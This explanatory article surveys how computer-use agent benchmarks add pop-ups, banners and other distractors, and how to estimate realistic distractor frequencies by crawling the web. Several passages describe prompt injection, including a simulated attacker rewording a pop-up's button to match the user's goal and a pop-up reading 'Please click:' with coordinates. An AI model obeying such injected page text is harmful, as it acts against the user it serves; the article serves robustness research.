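# Building realistic distractor distributions for testing computer-use agents

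## What computer-use agents, distractors and distractor distributions are

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical interface, such as a browser or desktop. On the open web, it encounters a lot of material unrelated to the task, such as advertisements, cookie consent banners, newsletter dialogs and chat windows. Such an item is a distractor if it can block, delay or redirect the agent's actions. A distractor distribution gives the probability that each distractor appears with a given size and position at a given moment during a given task.

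Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. Most established benchmarks use pages without distractors. Since about 2024, several research groups have added pop-ups, banners and other interference, and agents succeed less often on the altered tasks. The size of the drop depends on which distractors the researchers add and how often. A benchmark meant to predict performance in real use therefore needs a distractor distribution close to the one agents encounter there.

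### The agent loop and the score

An agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, describes the steps. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which replies with one or more actions, such as left-clicking at given pixel coordinates, typing a string, or requesting a screenshot. The program performs these actions in order on a virtual machine and returns the results, including any new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies with text alone or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

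Claude can send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. If a distractor such as a dialog opens just after the click, the typing may go into the dialog, because Claude chose both actions before it received a screenshot showing it.

Agents also differ in what they observe. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) separates screen images from textual representations. On the web, the text comes from the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of the elements on a page, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified version made for screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each line of the accessibility tree names an element and gives it a reference, so the agent can click "Pricing" by reference instead of by coordinates. The tree often has no useful entry for content inside frames from other domains, and many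 display ads load in such frames. An ad that fills a quarter of the screenshot may therefore be almost absent from the tree. A tree can also list a button that an open dialog covers on screen.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because tree data can be incomplete or missing. It also describes a recent trend toward screenshot-only input. Agents can also operate interfaces through code, and OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model do so by writing short scripts.

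The choice among these routes can change results a great deal. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on short tasks with 97 kinds of interface component, such as date pickers and sliders. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks when it had screenshots and the accessibility tree, but 48.9% when it had only screenshots and had to click by coordinates. Across models, the gap between these two modes was wider on cluttered pages. A finding about distraction therefore applies to a model used with a particular way of observing and acting.

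Most interactive benchmarks score a task by checking the state in which the agent leaves the interface. In one of Guan and colleagues' tasks, a page holds three similar tables, and the agent must filter the table of invoices to late payments in euros and click that table's "Apply" button. A program then inspects the page, and the agent fails if it selects the right filters without applying them or if it filters a neighbouring table. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Android phones, checks the interface after every action and ignores the path the agent took, so the agent may take detours and backtrack. It does not rely on the agent's own report that it has finished, because small models may omit the report and larger ones may give it too early.

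Under such a rule, the only penalty for closing a banner is the steps it takes, but those steps can still decide the result when the limit is tight. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows ten steps per run, so two dialogs that take one click each use up a fifth of them.

### When an action counts as distracted

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, gave an early formal definition of distraction. They assume that the user and the agent both mean well, and that the environment is not malicious but contains unrelated content. At each step t the agent observes a state s and chooses an action. The state has two parts:

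s = (c_use, c_dist)

Here c_use is the content that is useful or necessary for the user's goal, and c_dist is irrelevant content that may suggest a different aim. The state also determines which actions are possible. An action is gold if it serves the goal, distracted if it follows the irrelevant content, and invalid if the screen does not allow it. Some possible actions, such as a harmless scroll, may fit none of these groups, and Ma and colleagues label them "other".

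Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room for 12 to 14 May. The hotel's page has date fields, a list of rooms and a "Book" button. A consent banner covers the bottom of the window, including the button. Fifteen seconds later, a dialog offering a discount to newsletter subscribers opens in the middle of the page and disables everything behind it.

| On the screen | Gold | Distracted | Invalid |
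|---|---|---|---|
| Consent banner over the "Book" button | Enter the dates, or click "Reject all" | Open the cookie policy | Click "Book" through the banner |
| Newsletter dialog in front of the page | Click the cross or "No thanks" | Enter an email address and subscribe | Type into the date fields behind the dialog |

The close button on the newsletter dialog is part of the distractor, but clicking it counts as a correct action because the booking can't continue until the dialog is gone. An agent can therefore identify the useful content correctly and still fail if it doesn't close the dialog first. When Ma and colleagues had models list the clickable elements before acting, GPT-4o and GPT-4v often tried to use controls visible behind the pop-up without closing it.

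The "Accept all" button on the consent banner is harder to label. In Ma and colleagues' pop-up tests, an agent that agrees to what the box proposes counts as distracted. But "Accept all" clears the page as quickly as "Reject all", and the user in this example gave no instruction about cookies. For a measure of distraction, it seems better to label both buttons gold and record the privacy choice separately. Consent banners are common enough for the labeling rule to affect the score, so benchmark developers need to publish whichever rule they adopt.

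Labels on single actions can also differ from scores for whole tasks. An agent that opens the cookie policy, goes back and completes the booking has taken one distracted action but passed the task. Wu and colleagues compared action sequences from clean and disturbed runs that both ended in success. On average, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other was 0.81 times the length of the clean sequence. Some of that difference would probably appear between two clean runs too, because agents rarely repeat themselves exactly, but the figure suggests that success rates don't capture much of the effect of interference. They can also fail to capture harm. An agent that subscribes the user to the newsletter and then books the right room passes any check that covers only the booking, which is why Wu and colleagues score unsafe actions separately.

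### Deception, attacks and faults

A site shows benign distractors to its visitors for ordinary reasons, such as a banner to collect consent, an ad to earn money or a dialog to gather subscribers. Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Ma and colleagues mention apps that label their uninstall button "Cruelly Leave". In a deliberate attack, somebody places content on a page to take control of the agent. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which text on the page is written to look like an instruction to the model. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows such text even when it conflicts with the user's instructions, and runs automatic classifiers over screenshots to detect it.

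A small change of wording can turn a benign pop-up into an attack. Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the user's goal and rewords the pop-up's accept button so that it seems to fit that goal. The share of GPT-4o's actions that were distracted rose from 5% to 39%, though the test covered only eight goals.

A distractor distribution should exclude attacks because the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one. Researchers can measure how often benign content appears by visiting pages, but an attacker looks for whatever works best against the agent. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made the same distinction for image recognition in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They measured average performance under common disturbances such as blur and fog, and distinguished it from worst-case performance against distortions tailored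 to the classifier.

Deceptive design is harder to separate from benign design. It does occur at some frequency on real websites, where many ordinary consent banners have a bright "Accept" button beside a faint "Reject" link. A program that collects pages can record the size and colour of the buttons, but not the designer's intent. The practical approach is to store such features and publish the rule used to classify banners as benign or deceptive.

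Faults, such as a lost connection, a crash or a page that never finishes loading, also differ in that the screen may contain no irrelevant content. c_dist is then empty, and the agent has nothing to ignore or close. It should wait, try again or tell the user. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) added two actions for these cases, one for waiting and one for calling a human.

Published benchmarks rarely keep these categories apart, and their vocabulary varies:

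- **Anomaly.** Yang and colleagues list seven anomalies: ad pop-ups, cookie pop-ups, login pages, captchas, actions without effect, slow loading and lost connections. Only the ad and the cookie pop-up are distractors in Ma and colleagues' sense. Chen and colleagues use "anomaly" and "interruption" for a range that runs from update prompts and battery warnings to crashes and Wi-Fi loss.
- **Corruption.** Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, apply nine corruptions to desktop tasks. Pop-ups, subtitles, stray marks and overlapping windows put irrelevant content on the screen. The other five are changes of resolution, accidental clicks, minimised windows, network errors and login checks.
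- **Noise.** For Wu and colleagues, noise is any outside disturbance, injected or natural, that interferes with an agent's perception, understanding or actions. Their 42 types include delays and plain overlays, and also fake search bars and deceptive video thumbnails.

An item can look like a distractor and still matter to the task. Chen and colleagues describe a map app that opens a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location, and closes if the agent refuses. The dialog looks like any other pop-up, but the task depends on the answer, so it is not a distractor. A workable test is to imagine the page without the item. If the task and its correct result stay the same, the item is a distractor.

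### The quantity to estimate

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as a classifier's accuracy averaged over corruptions, with probabilities that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. The corresponding quantity for distractors is the expected success drop:

Δ = Σₓ Q(x) · Σ_d P(d | x) · [S(x, none) − S(x, d)]

- x is a task, together with the site on which the agent does it.
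- Q(x) is the share of real use that consists of task x.
- d is everything distracting that appears during one attempt: which items, how large, where, when and with what text. One possible value of d is "none".
- P(d | x) is the distractor distribution, the probability of d given the task. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition the corruption does not depend on the image. Here the condition is essential, because a hotel site and a tax office show their visitors different things.
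- S(x, d) is the probability that the agent completes x when d appears. It is a probability because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. S(x, none) is its success rate in clean runs.

The bracketed term is the drop in success rate, in percentage points, for one task and one set of distractors. The two sums average this drop over the distractors that occur with task x, and then over tasks.

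Comparing published figures requires checking how each defines S. Wu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, whereas a user who sends an agent to book a room normally gets one run. If an agent's single-run success rate falls from 80% to 50%, and runs are independent, its rate on their measure falls only from 99% to 88%.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pop-ups lowered the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, from 24.2% to 10.3%, and that of GPT-4o from 5.4% to 1.4%. UI-TARS had the larger drop in percentage points (13.9 against 3.9), but GPT-4o had the larger drop relative to its original success rate (73% against 58%).

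An invented example shows the role of P. Agents A and B both complete 80% of hotel bookings on clean pages. The consent banner lowers A's rate by 4 percentage points and B's by 12. The newsletter dialog lowers A's rate by 30 and B's by 10. For simplicity, the banner and the dialog never appear in the same run.

| Distractor distribution | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in 50% of runs, dialog in 50% | 17.0 points | 11.0 points |
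| Banner in 60%, dialog in 10%, neither in 30% | 5.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Dialog in every run | 30.0 points | 10.0 points |

In the second row, A's drop is 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.4. A is the same agent in every row, but its drop ranges from 5.4 to 30 points. The ranking also changes, with B looking more robust if both distractors are equally common and A looking more robust if banners are much more common than dialogs. If the second row describes real use, a benchmark built on it is a representative test. The last row is a stress test, which exposes a weakness by presenting a difficult condition more often than it occurs in real use. A's developers can use the result to decide what to repair, but it doesn't measure how often A will fail for a user.

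Real results vary by type at least as widely. Wu and colleagues found relative drops from near zero for some kinds of noise to 100% for others. In Sun and colleagues' tests, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 23.3% of tasks with stray marks on the screen, only slightly less than on a clean screen, but on 10.3% with pop-ups. Their headline average for this model, 18.7%, is the unweighted mean of ten conditions, including the clean one. The mean over the nine corruptions alone is 18.1%.

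Equal shares are common. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each of their 15 corruptions the same weight in the final score, even though they had defined robustness with real-world frequencies. A plain mean over types is still a choice of P, and in Sun and colleagues' case it is one under which an agent loses its network connection as often as it meets a pop-up. Equal shares can also hide double counting. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats image corruptions as overlapping when networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other, and offers a way to detect when a benchmark gives some corruptions too much importance.

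## How current benchmarks choose their distractors

Since 2024, at least seven research groups have built benchmarks that add distractors, faults or both to agents' tasks. Each group chose which types to include, what the added items look like, and how often and when they appear. These choices determine the benchmark's distribution P(d | x), even if its developers never write it down. Developers usually base the types on experience of real interfaces but choose the frequencies themselves, and none of the seven groups reports setting frequencies from measurements of websites or devices.

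*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten artificial websites. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, which runs on an Android emulator. The table lists these two and the five others.

| Benchmark | Test material | Size | Newest general models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2024 | Single screenshots | 1,198 samples | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) |
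| GUI-Robust, Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Recorded screenshots of websites and Windows programs | 5,318 tasks, 200 of them abnormal | GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
| D-GARA, Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Android apps in an emulator | 152 tasks in 8 apps | GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
| AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine | 369 tasks × 9 corruptions = 3,321 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
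| StressWeb, Bai and colleagues, 2026 | Ten generated websites | 149 tasks × 7 settings = 1,043 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 (2025) |
| AnTrap, Gan and colleagues, 2026 | Android emulator | 236 tasks, 10 types of trap | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 (2026) |
| RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Saved web pages and Android apps | 207 tasks, 42 types of noise | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) |

### Where the types come from

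Yang and colleagues identified their seven anomalies from recordings of volunteers doing their usual tasks on websites and desktop programs they knew well. Automation software saved a screenshot and the position of every element the volunteers used. The 5,318 sessions cover 392 sites and programs, including nearly all the popular Chinese platforms.

Recordings like these could also show how often people encounter each anomaly during a task, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many sessions contained each one. Their 200 abnormal tasks make up 3.8% of the collection, but 200 is a round number and looks like a quota. The volunteers' earlier visits to the sites would also bias a count. On a familiar site, a person has usually already answered the consent banner and logged in, while an agent that starts with a fresh browser profile is likely to see both the banner and a login prompt.

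Gan and colleagues instead recorded three small models attempting 600 everyday tasks, such as messaging, navigation and shopping, in more than 30 apps on physical Android phones. Two of the authors then reviewed every step, even in successful runs. They drafted categories from 150 tasks and refined them on the other 450, ending with ten types of problem. Only the type they call "external interruption" consists of distractors: permission requests, dialogs, notification banners and full-screen ads. The rest are faults, such as a frozen screen, and the agent's own mistakes, such as a tap that lands beside its target. No other group in the table came as close to observing what agents encounter in use. However, Gan and colleagues used the recordings only to identify the types, and then tested every type equally often, regardless of how often it appeared in the recordings.

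Chen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues chose their distractor types from general experience. All three groups describe these types as common in everyday use but give no measurements to support this. Ma and colleagues likewise picked four familiar scenarios: pop-up boxes, search results, product recommendations and chat windows.

Bai and colleagues derived their list from a model of the agent loop. They split each round into perception, choice of action and execution, and designed two disturbances for each stage:

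- **Perception.** One setting distorts the layout, and another clutters the page code with hidden elements and broken-up text.
- **Choice of action.** Some buttons respond only to a double click. A notice on the page explains this in one setting but not in the other.
- **Execution.** Actions fail at random in one setting, and pop-ups interrupt the task in the other.

A list built this way covers every stage, but it doesn't show how often each disturbance occurs. Buttons that need a double click are rare on the web, yet they lowered scores the most. The mean score was 53.9% on clean pages, 43.0% when pop-ups appeared, and 26.2% when buttons needed a double click and no notice said so.

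### Who writes the content

Ma and colleagues had a language model write most of their distractors. For the 662 pop-up samples, they used a web shop's home page and three pop-up layouts: one button, two buttons or a four-option checkbox. GPT-4 wrote a goal for the user, a different goal for the pop-up to promote, and the headline and button labels. A program then inserted the pop-up into the page and took a screenshot. In 250 search samples, a fake result written by GPT-4 appears among real Google results. In 176 shopping samples, a fake product replaces a real one. The last 110 samples show a Discord chat whose messages give instructions for a different task, which comes close to prompt injection.

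A small team could use this method to produce many variants cheaply. But the pop-ups all appear on the same shop template, and the advertisements GPT-4 generates may not resemble the ones advertisers run.

Gan and colleagues offer two sources of pop-up text. One is a bank of 92 templates, made up of 21 permission requests, 32 dialogs, 31 notification banners and 8 full-screen ads. The other is the agent's own model, which writes the pop-up during the run from the name of the open app and a short specification. For a permission request, the specification is a title of three to six words, a message of 10 to 20 words and two buttons. These pop-ups fit the app, but each agent sees different ones, written by its own model, which makes scores harder to compare between agents.

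Chen et al. and Sun et al. keep the wording of their distractors in configuration files, so other researchers can change it without editing the program. One example pop-up from Sun et al. reads "Please click:" followed by a pair of screen coordinates. A messaging app is unlikely to show this to a person, and it resembles an instruction aimed at an agent. If the scored runs used similar text, the pop-up results from Sun et al. measure how agents respond to something closer to an attack than to a benign distraction.

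Other groups kept more of the real web. Wu and colleagues saved copies of pages from sites such as Google, the BBC, Amazon and YouTube, then used a program to add artificial distractors to each copy. The saved pages may also keep the sites' own ads, in which case even the runs without added distractors contain some distraction. Yang and colleagues tested on screenshots that include real pop-ups, but a screenshot can't respond to what the agent does.

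The buttons on a dialog can matter as much as its wording. Chen and colleagues compared dialogs that offer an easy way out, such as "Close" beside "Install Now", with dialogs that offer only the harder route. They took the tasks each model had completed without interruptions and measured how many it still completed with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, still completed 96% with the easy option and 41% without it. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a model trained to operate phones, completed 82% and 9%. A distractor distribution therefore needs to specify both how often dialogs appear and how often they have a simple close button.

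### What sets frequency and timing

Most of these benchmarks include a disturbance in every distracted run. Their results therefore estimate how much success drops once a particular distractor has appeared, which is the bracketed term in the formula for Δ. They leave out the runs in which no distractor would have appeared.

Sun and colleagues ran all 369 tasks of OSWorld, an established set of desktop tasks, once under each of nine corruptions. The configuration file sets details such as the step at which an accidental click occurs.

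Gan and colleagues set a trap probability that controls only when the trap appears, because every scored run contains exactly one. At each step, the program triggers a trap with a probability of 0.16 until one has occurred. If a run ends without a trap, the program repeats it up to ten times, and the researchers exclude any run that still has none.

The constant chance per step also favours early interruptions. In a long enough run, about half of all traps arrive within the first four steps, because 1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50. The program triggers no traps in the last fifth of the original step budget, and it extends the budget by 15% to give the agent time to recover. This timing differs from that of the hotel site described earlier, where the consent banner is present from the start.

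Chen and colleagues time interruptions to the content of the screen, using a program that reads the interface text and triggers an interruption when it finds enough keywords. On the navigation page of a map app, for example, the program opens a request for the phone's location if it finds at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". Real apps often ask for permission when they need it, so this rule captures some of the task dependence that P(d | x) requires.

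They are also the only group to argue for unequal frequencies on grounds of realism. Their interruptions have the following shares:

| Type of interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| Network problems, such as lost Wi-Fi | 42.8% |
| Battery and overheating warnings | 28.3% |
| Update prompts and feedback forms | 10.5% |
| App crashes and freezes | 9.2% |
| Permission requests | 9.2% |

Chen and colleagues write that these proportions "realistically model their real-world frequency", but they cite no measurement. The proportions may also depend on where the agent runs. For example, an agent on someone's phone can encounter a low-battery warning, but a virtual phone in a data centre normally has no battery.

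Bai and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and set its disturbances to what they call a moderate level. In the setting with failing actions, each attempt has a 0.35 probability of having no effect. They do not state how often pop-ups appear, but their human baseline allows a rough estimate. People needed 7.0 steps per task on clean pages and 9.7 with pop-ups. If each pop-up took one click to close, people met between two and three per task on average, which is a lot for a task of seven steps. They met fewer if some pop-ups took several clicks.

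When researchers average over distractor types, the weight of pop-ups depends on how many types they include. Sun and colleagues include pop-ups as one of nine corruptions, Bai and colleagues as one of six disturbances, and Gan and colleagues as one of ten traps. Ma and colleagues use pop-ups in 55% of their samples, but their overall figures seem to be plain means over four scenarios, which would give pop-ups a weight of 25%. The weight thus ranges from 10% to 25%, and none of these values reflects how often agents encounter pop-ups.

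### How much success fell

The early results are hard to convert into a drop in task success because Ma and colleagues scored one action per screenshot. Across the four scenarios, GPT-4o followed the distractor in 9.1% of samples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14.3% and Zhipu's GLM-4v in 28.4%. A low rate doesn't always mean a model resists distraction. SeeClick, a small model for operating interfaces, followed only 2.2% of the pop-ups, but 91.2% of its actions on those screens were invalid.

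Yang and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of normal tasks and 4.7% of abnormal ones. The general-purpose models they tested scored near zero on both because they rarely gave the right coordinates. The gap for UI-TARS is hard to interpret, partly because the 302 normal and 197 abnormal tasks in this comparison are different tasks and may differ in difficulty. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because a run counts as a success only if every action matches the recorded answer. For an ad pop-up, that answer is to report it to a human and then close it, so an agent that closes the ad without reporting it fails even if it finishes the job.

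Three later benchmarks report results for pop-ups separately and compare them with clean runs of the same tasks. Their scores are not directly comparable because each benchmark uses a different metric. Sun and colleagues report the share of tasks completed, Bai and colleagues report the share of intermediate and final checkpoints passed, and Gan and colleagues report the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs.

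| Agent model | Tested by | Clean | With pop-ups | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Sun and colleagues | 24.2% | 10.3% | 13.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Gan and colleagues | 29.7% | 28.0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sun and colleagues | 8.1% | 5.2% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bai and colleagues | 59.3% | 49.0% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bai and colleagues | 55.0% | 42.3% | 12.7 |
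| GPT-5.2 | Bai and colleagues | 55.5% | 39.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gan and colleagues | 72.9% | 61.9% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gan and colleagues | 65.3% | 55.1% | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gan and colleagues | 74.2% | 64.8% | 9.4 |
| People | Bai and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| People | Gan and colleagues | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 |

Pop-ups lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by 13.9 points on a desktop and 1.7 on a phone. The platform, the scoring rule and the pop-ups all differ between the two tests, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the gap. Each drop reflects the particular pop-ups and setting that the researchers chose. Drops are also harder to interpret when scores are low even without pop-ups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.2% of the desktop tasks without pop-ups (about 16 tasks) and 1.4% with them (about 5).

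In both human baselines, people took extra steps to close pop-ups but failed no tasks because of them. The models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the table lost between 9 and 16 points, except Gemini 2.5 Pro on the desktop tasks. It lost only 2.9 points, but it had completed just 8.1% of those tasks without pop-ups.

Chen and colleagues measured drops of 8.6 to 32.9 points across five models, with a mean of 17.5. They also report what share of the tasks solved in clean runs each model solved again with interruptions. For GPT-4o the share is 66.7%, but interruptions probably don't account for all of the missing third. GPT-4o solved 105 of the 152 tasks in clean runs and 92 with interruptions, but only 70 in both. An interruption can hardly make a task easier, so most of the 22 tasks it solved only with interruptions probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The same variation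 must explain some of the 35 tasks it solved only in clean runs, and repeated clean runs would show how many.

An average over distractor types can also hide an effect on one of them. Gan and colleagues compared models that reason at length before acting with versions of the same models that do not. Averaged over all ten traps, the reasoning versions lost about as much as the others, and they concluded that reasoning does not improve robustness. For interruptions alone, however, the reasoning version lost less in three of four pairs, with the largest difference for Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost 3.4 points with reasoning and 14.0 without. Four pairs are too few to establish whether reasoning helps with interruptions, but a developer who cares mainly about pop-ups could draw the wrong conclusion from the average.

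The choice of distractors also matters for training. Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B, another small model for operating interfaces, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The model completed 43.2% of tasks with an interruption before training, 45.3% after practising on clean tasks, and 54.2% after practising with interruptions. It reached only 46.2% when all ten traps appeared in equal shares during training. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, but the researchers generated the interruptions in the same way for both, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with these particular pop-ups.

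Wu and colleagues tested the newest models in this group of benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the seven benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra. Wu and colleagues used seven agent programs, running six with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own with Claude Opus 4.8. With noise, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs fell for every program. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 42.9% for the five web and desktop programs, and was 35.8% and 78.6% for the two phone programs.

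The program around the model strongly influenced these results. With Self-Operating Computer, which works from screenshots, GPT-5.5 solved 85.6% of clean tasks and 71.4% with noise, a drop of 14.2 points (16.6% in relative terms). With WebVoyager, which also uses text from the page, it solved 31.3% and 17.9%, a drop of 13.4 points (42.9% in relative terms).

Noise that affects timing, such as delays and interruptions, caused a mean relative drop of 35.3%, while changes to the look of the page caused 16.0%. The figures for individual types range from near zero to 100% and are much less certain, because the 207 tasks are split among 42 types, an average of about five each. The phone results come from only 35 tasks, and the 78.6% drop there is from 14 solved tasks to 3.

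Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge whether each run avoided unsafe actions, after checking a sample of its judgments against human judgments. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of safe runs fell from 98.6% without noise to 78.6% with it, the largest fall among the web and desktop programs. Because the 42 types include deceptive elements, this figure can't show how much harm benign distractors alone would cause.

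## Choosing and crawling a sample of the web

To base a benchmark's distractor frequencies on real websites, researchers need a sampling frame (the list of sites or pages they sample from) and a crawler (a program that opens each page in a browser and records what appears). Both affect which distractors end up in the data.

### What each list counts

Most sampling frames rank sites by their popularity with people, but they measure it in different ways. Some use DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses.

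| Frame | What puts a site or page on it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| CrUX (Chrome User Experience Report) | Page loads by Chrome users who share their data | Web origin, such as https://shop.example.com |
| Cisco Umbrella | DNS lookups through Cisco's service | Any internet name |
| Majestic | Links from other sites | Domain |
| Tranco | High ranks on five other lists | Registered domain, such as example.com |
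| HTTP Archive | Presence in CrUX | Home pages and some inner pages |
| A search engine's crawl | Discovery by the search engine's crawler | Single page |

Tranco combines Umbrella, Majestic, CrUX, Farsight and Cloudflare Radar. A domain in place n on a list earns 1/n points, and Tranco adds up the points from all five lists over 30 days. A domain that tops one list and is missing from the other four earns 1 point a day, twice as much as a domain in tenth place on all five, which earns 0.5. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) points out that Umbrella covers names for any kind of internet service, so this scoring favours some domains that nobody browses.

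*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) drew 3,000 domains from the Tranco list, and 939 failed to load. DNS returned no address for 498 of these, mostly because the name belonged to infrastructure such as akamai.net. The crawler caused other failures. Four months later, Clarke and Mehrnezhad got responses from 157 of the 939 by adding "www." or using an unencrypted connection.

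The lists overlap little. *Toppling Top Lists* (Ruth, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared them with request logs from Cloudflare, which delivers web content for about a quarter of top sites. CrUX came closest to the logs on all seven measures of popularity, and most other lists captured the set of popular sites poorly. The test covers only Cloudflare's customers, and the 2022 version of Tranco didn't yet include CrUX and relied on a list that has since closed. CrUX still looks like the better starting point, because it counts pages that people open. It gives only rank ranges, such as the top 1,000 or top 10,000, but that is enough to draw separate samples of very popular and less popular sites.

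HTTP Archive's *Methodology* (2025) describes a monthly public crawl of 16.2 million sites from the Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX). The crawl is large enough to keep random error small, but an unweighted percentage counts a little-known blog as much as a major shop, so the results need weighting by traffic.

A search engine's crawl provides single pages, including pages other than homepages. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 2,364 pages on 2,353 domains from a production crawl at Google. With about one page per domain, the sample can't show how distractors change during a visit. A search engine also has little reason to index checkout pages or pages behind a login, where agents do some of their work. Common Crawl is public, unlike Google's internal crawl, but *Web Crawl Refusals* found that at least 1.68% of the sites in one Common Crawl snapshot explicitly refused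 its crawler.

### Home pages and inner pages

Most lists contain sites rather than individual pages, so the simplest crawl opens only each site's home page. HTTP Archive warns that a home page does not necessarily represent its site. It has added secondary pages to its crawl, but some of its published statistics still cover only home pages. An agent that books a hotel room may take one step on the home page and the rest on search results, room descriptions and forms.

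Some third-party content loads only on these inner pages. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025), in *Beyond the Crawl*, paid 30 people to browse 3,000 sites from CrUX. They looked for fingerprinting, in which a script identifies a device from properties such as its fonts and graphics hardware, and found it on 471 sites. They then sent a crawler to the same 14,895 pages, and it missed the fingerprinting on 211 of the 471 sites. On 61 of those 211, the scripts ran only on content or login pages, so any crawl limited to home pages would have missed them. Fingerprinting is invisible, so it is not a distractor, but like many ads it depends on third-party scripts.

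The way a crawler reaches inner pages also affects how often it sees consent banners. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, crawled 2,000 popular sites with several browser set-ups and two AI agents, aiming for up to ten pages per site. Their main crawls kept one browser session per site, but for one comparison they opened every page in a fresh browser, which would inflate a count of banners. If an agent visits six pages and answers the banner on the first, the banner appears on only that page in a single session, but on all six if each page opens in a fresh browser.

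### Settings during the crawl

**Location.** The crawler's location especially affects which consent banners it sees, because British and EU law require consent for most non-essential cookies. HTTP Archive crawls from data centres in the United States, so it misses banners that sites show only to European visitors. The location to match is that of the agent's browser, which may run in a data centre far from the user.

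The type of network also has an effect. For *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (2021), Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues opened 25,000 home pages from a home connection, a university network and a cloud provider. On each network they ran two versions of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. The stock version ran headless (without a visible window) and identified itself as such. The stealth version had a window and hid common signs of automation. All six browsers opened each page almost simultaneously, and they repeated the crawl three times.

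They then compared how many requests went to each known advertising or tracking domain, counting only differences of about 1.4 times or more. With the stealth browser, 5.4% of these domains received more requests from the home connection than from the cloud, and 2.9% received fewer.

**Browser and window.** The browser set-up made a larger difference. On the home connection, 9.8% of advertising and tracking domains received more requests from the stealth browser, and 8.9% received more from the stock one. Jueckstock and colleagues write that a stock crawler misses up to 19% of these domains, but almost half of that figure consists of domains it contacted more often. They suggest that when some providers refuse an obvious bot, others take their place. If so, a crawler may record a realistic number of ads but the wrong ones. *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (Demir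 and Große-Kampmann, 2022) likewise reports that the trackers identified on a page can vary by 25% with the browser configuration.

Window size changes how much of the view a distractor covers. A full-width banner 200 pixels high covers 19% of HTTP Archive's desktop window, which is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but 28% of a window 720 pixels high. The crawl should therefore use the same window size as the agents.

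HTTP Archive visits every page logged out and with an empty cache, so it loads consent banners and first-visit offers but not notices for logged-in customers or ads chosen from past browsing. This setup suits testing agents that start each task in a clean browser, but not agents that work in the user's own browser.

**Waiting time.** Jueckstock and colleagues kept each page open for 15 seconds. In a pilot test, waits of up to 60 seconds did not increase the number of pages that finished loading. But timed dialogs open after a page has loaded, and the newsletter dialog in the hotel example would appear just as their crawler closed the page. Huang and colleagues waited until network traffic and layout had settled. This catches slow pop-ups but can miss timed dialogs, because a page can be still for some time before one opens. Clarke and Mehrnezhad waited 60 seconds.

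Agents stay on web pages longer than people. On pages that both visited, Sakib and colleagues recorded a median visit of 6.8 seconds for people and 26.6 seconds for one of their agents, so a dialog that appears after 15 seconds would reach the agent more often. A crawler can stay as long as a slow agent and record when each item appears. Researchers can then cut the recording to match any shorter visit.

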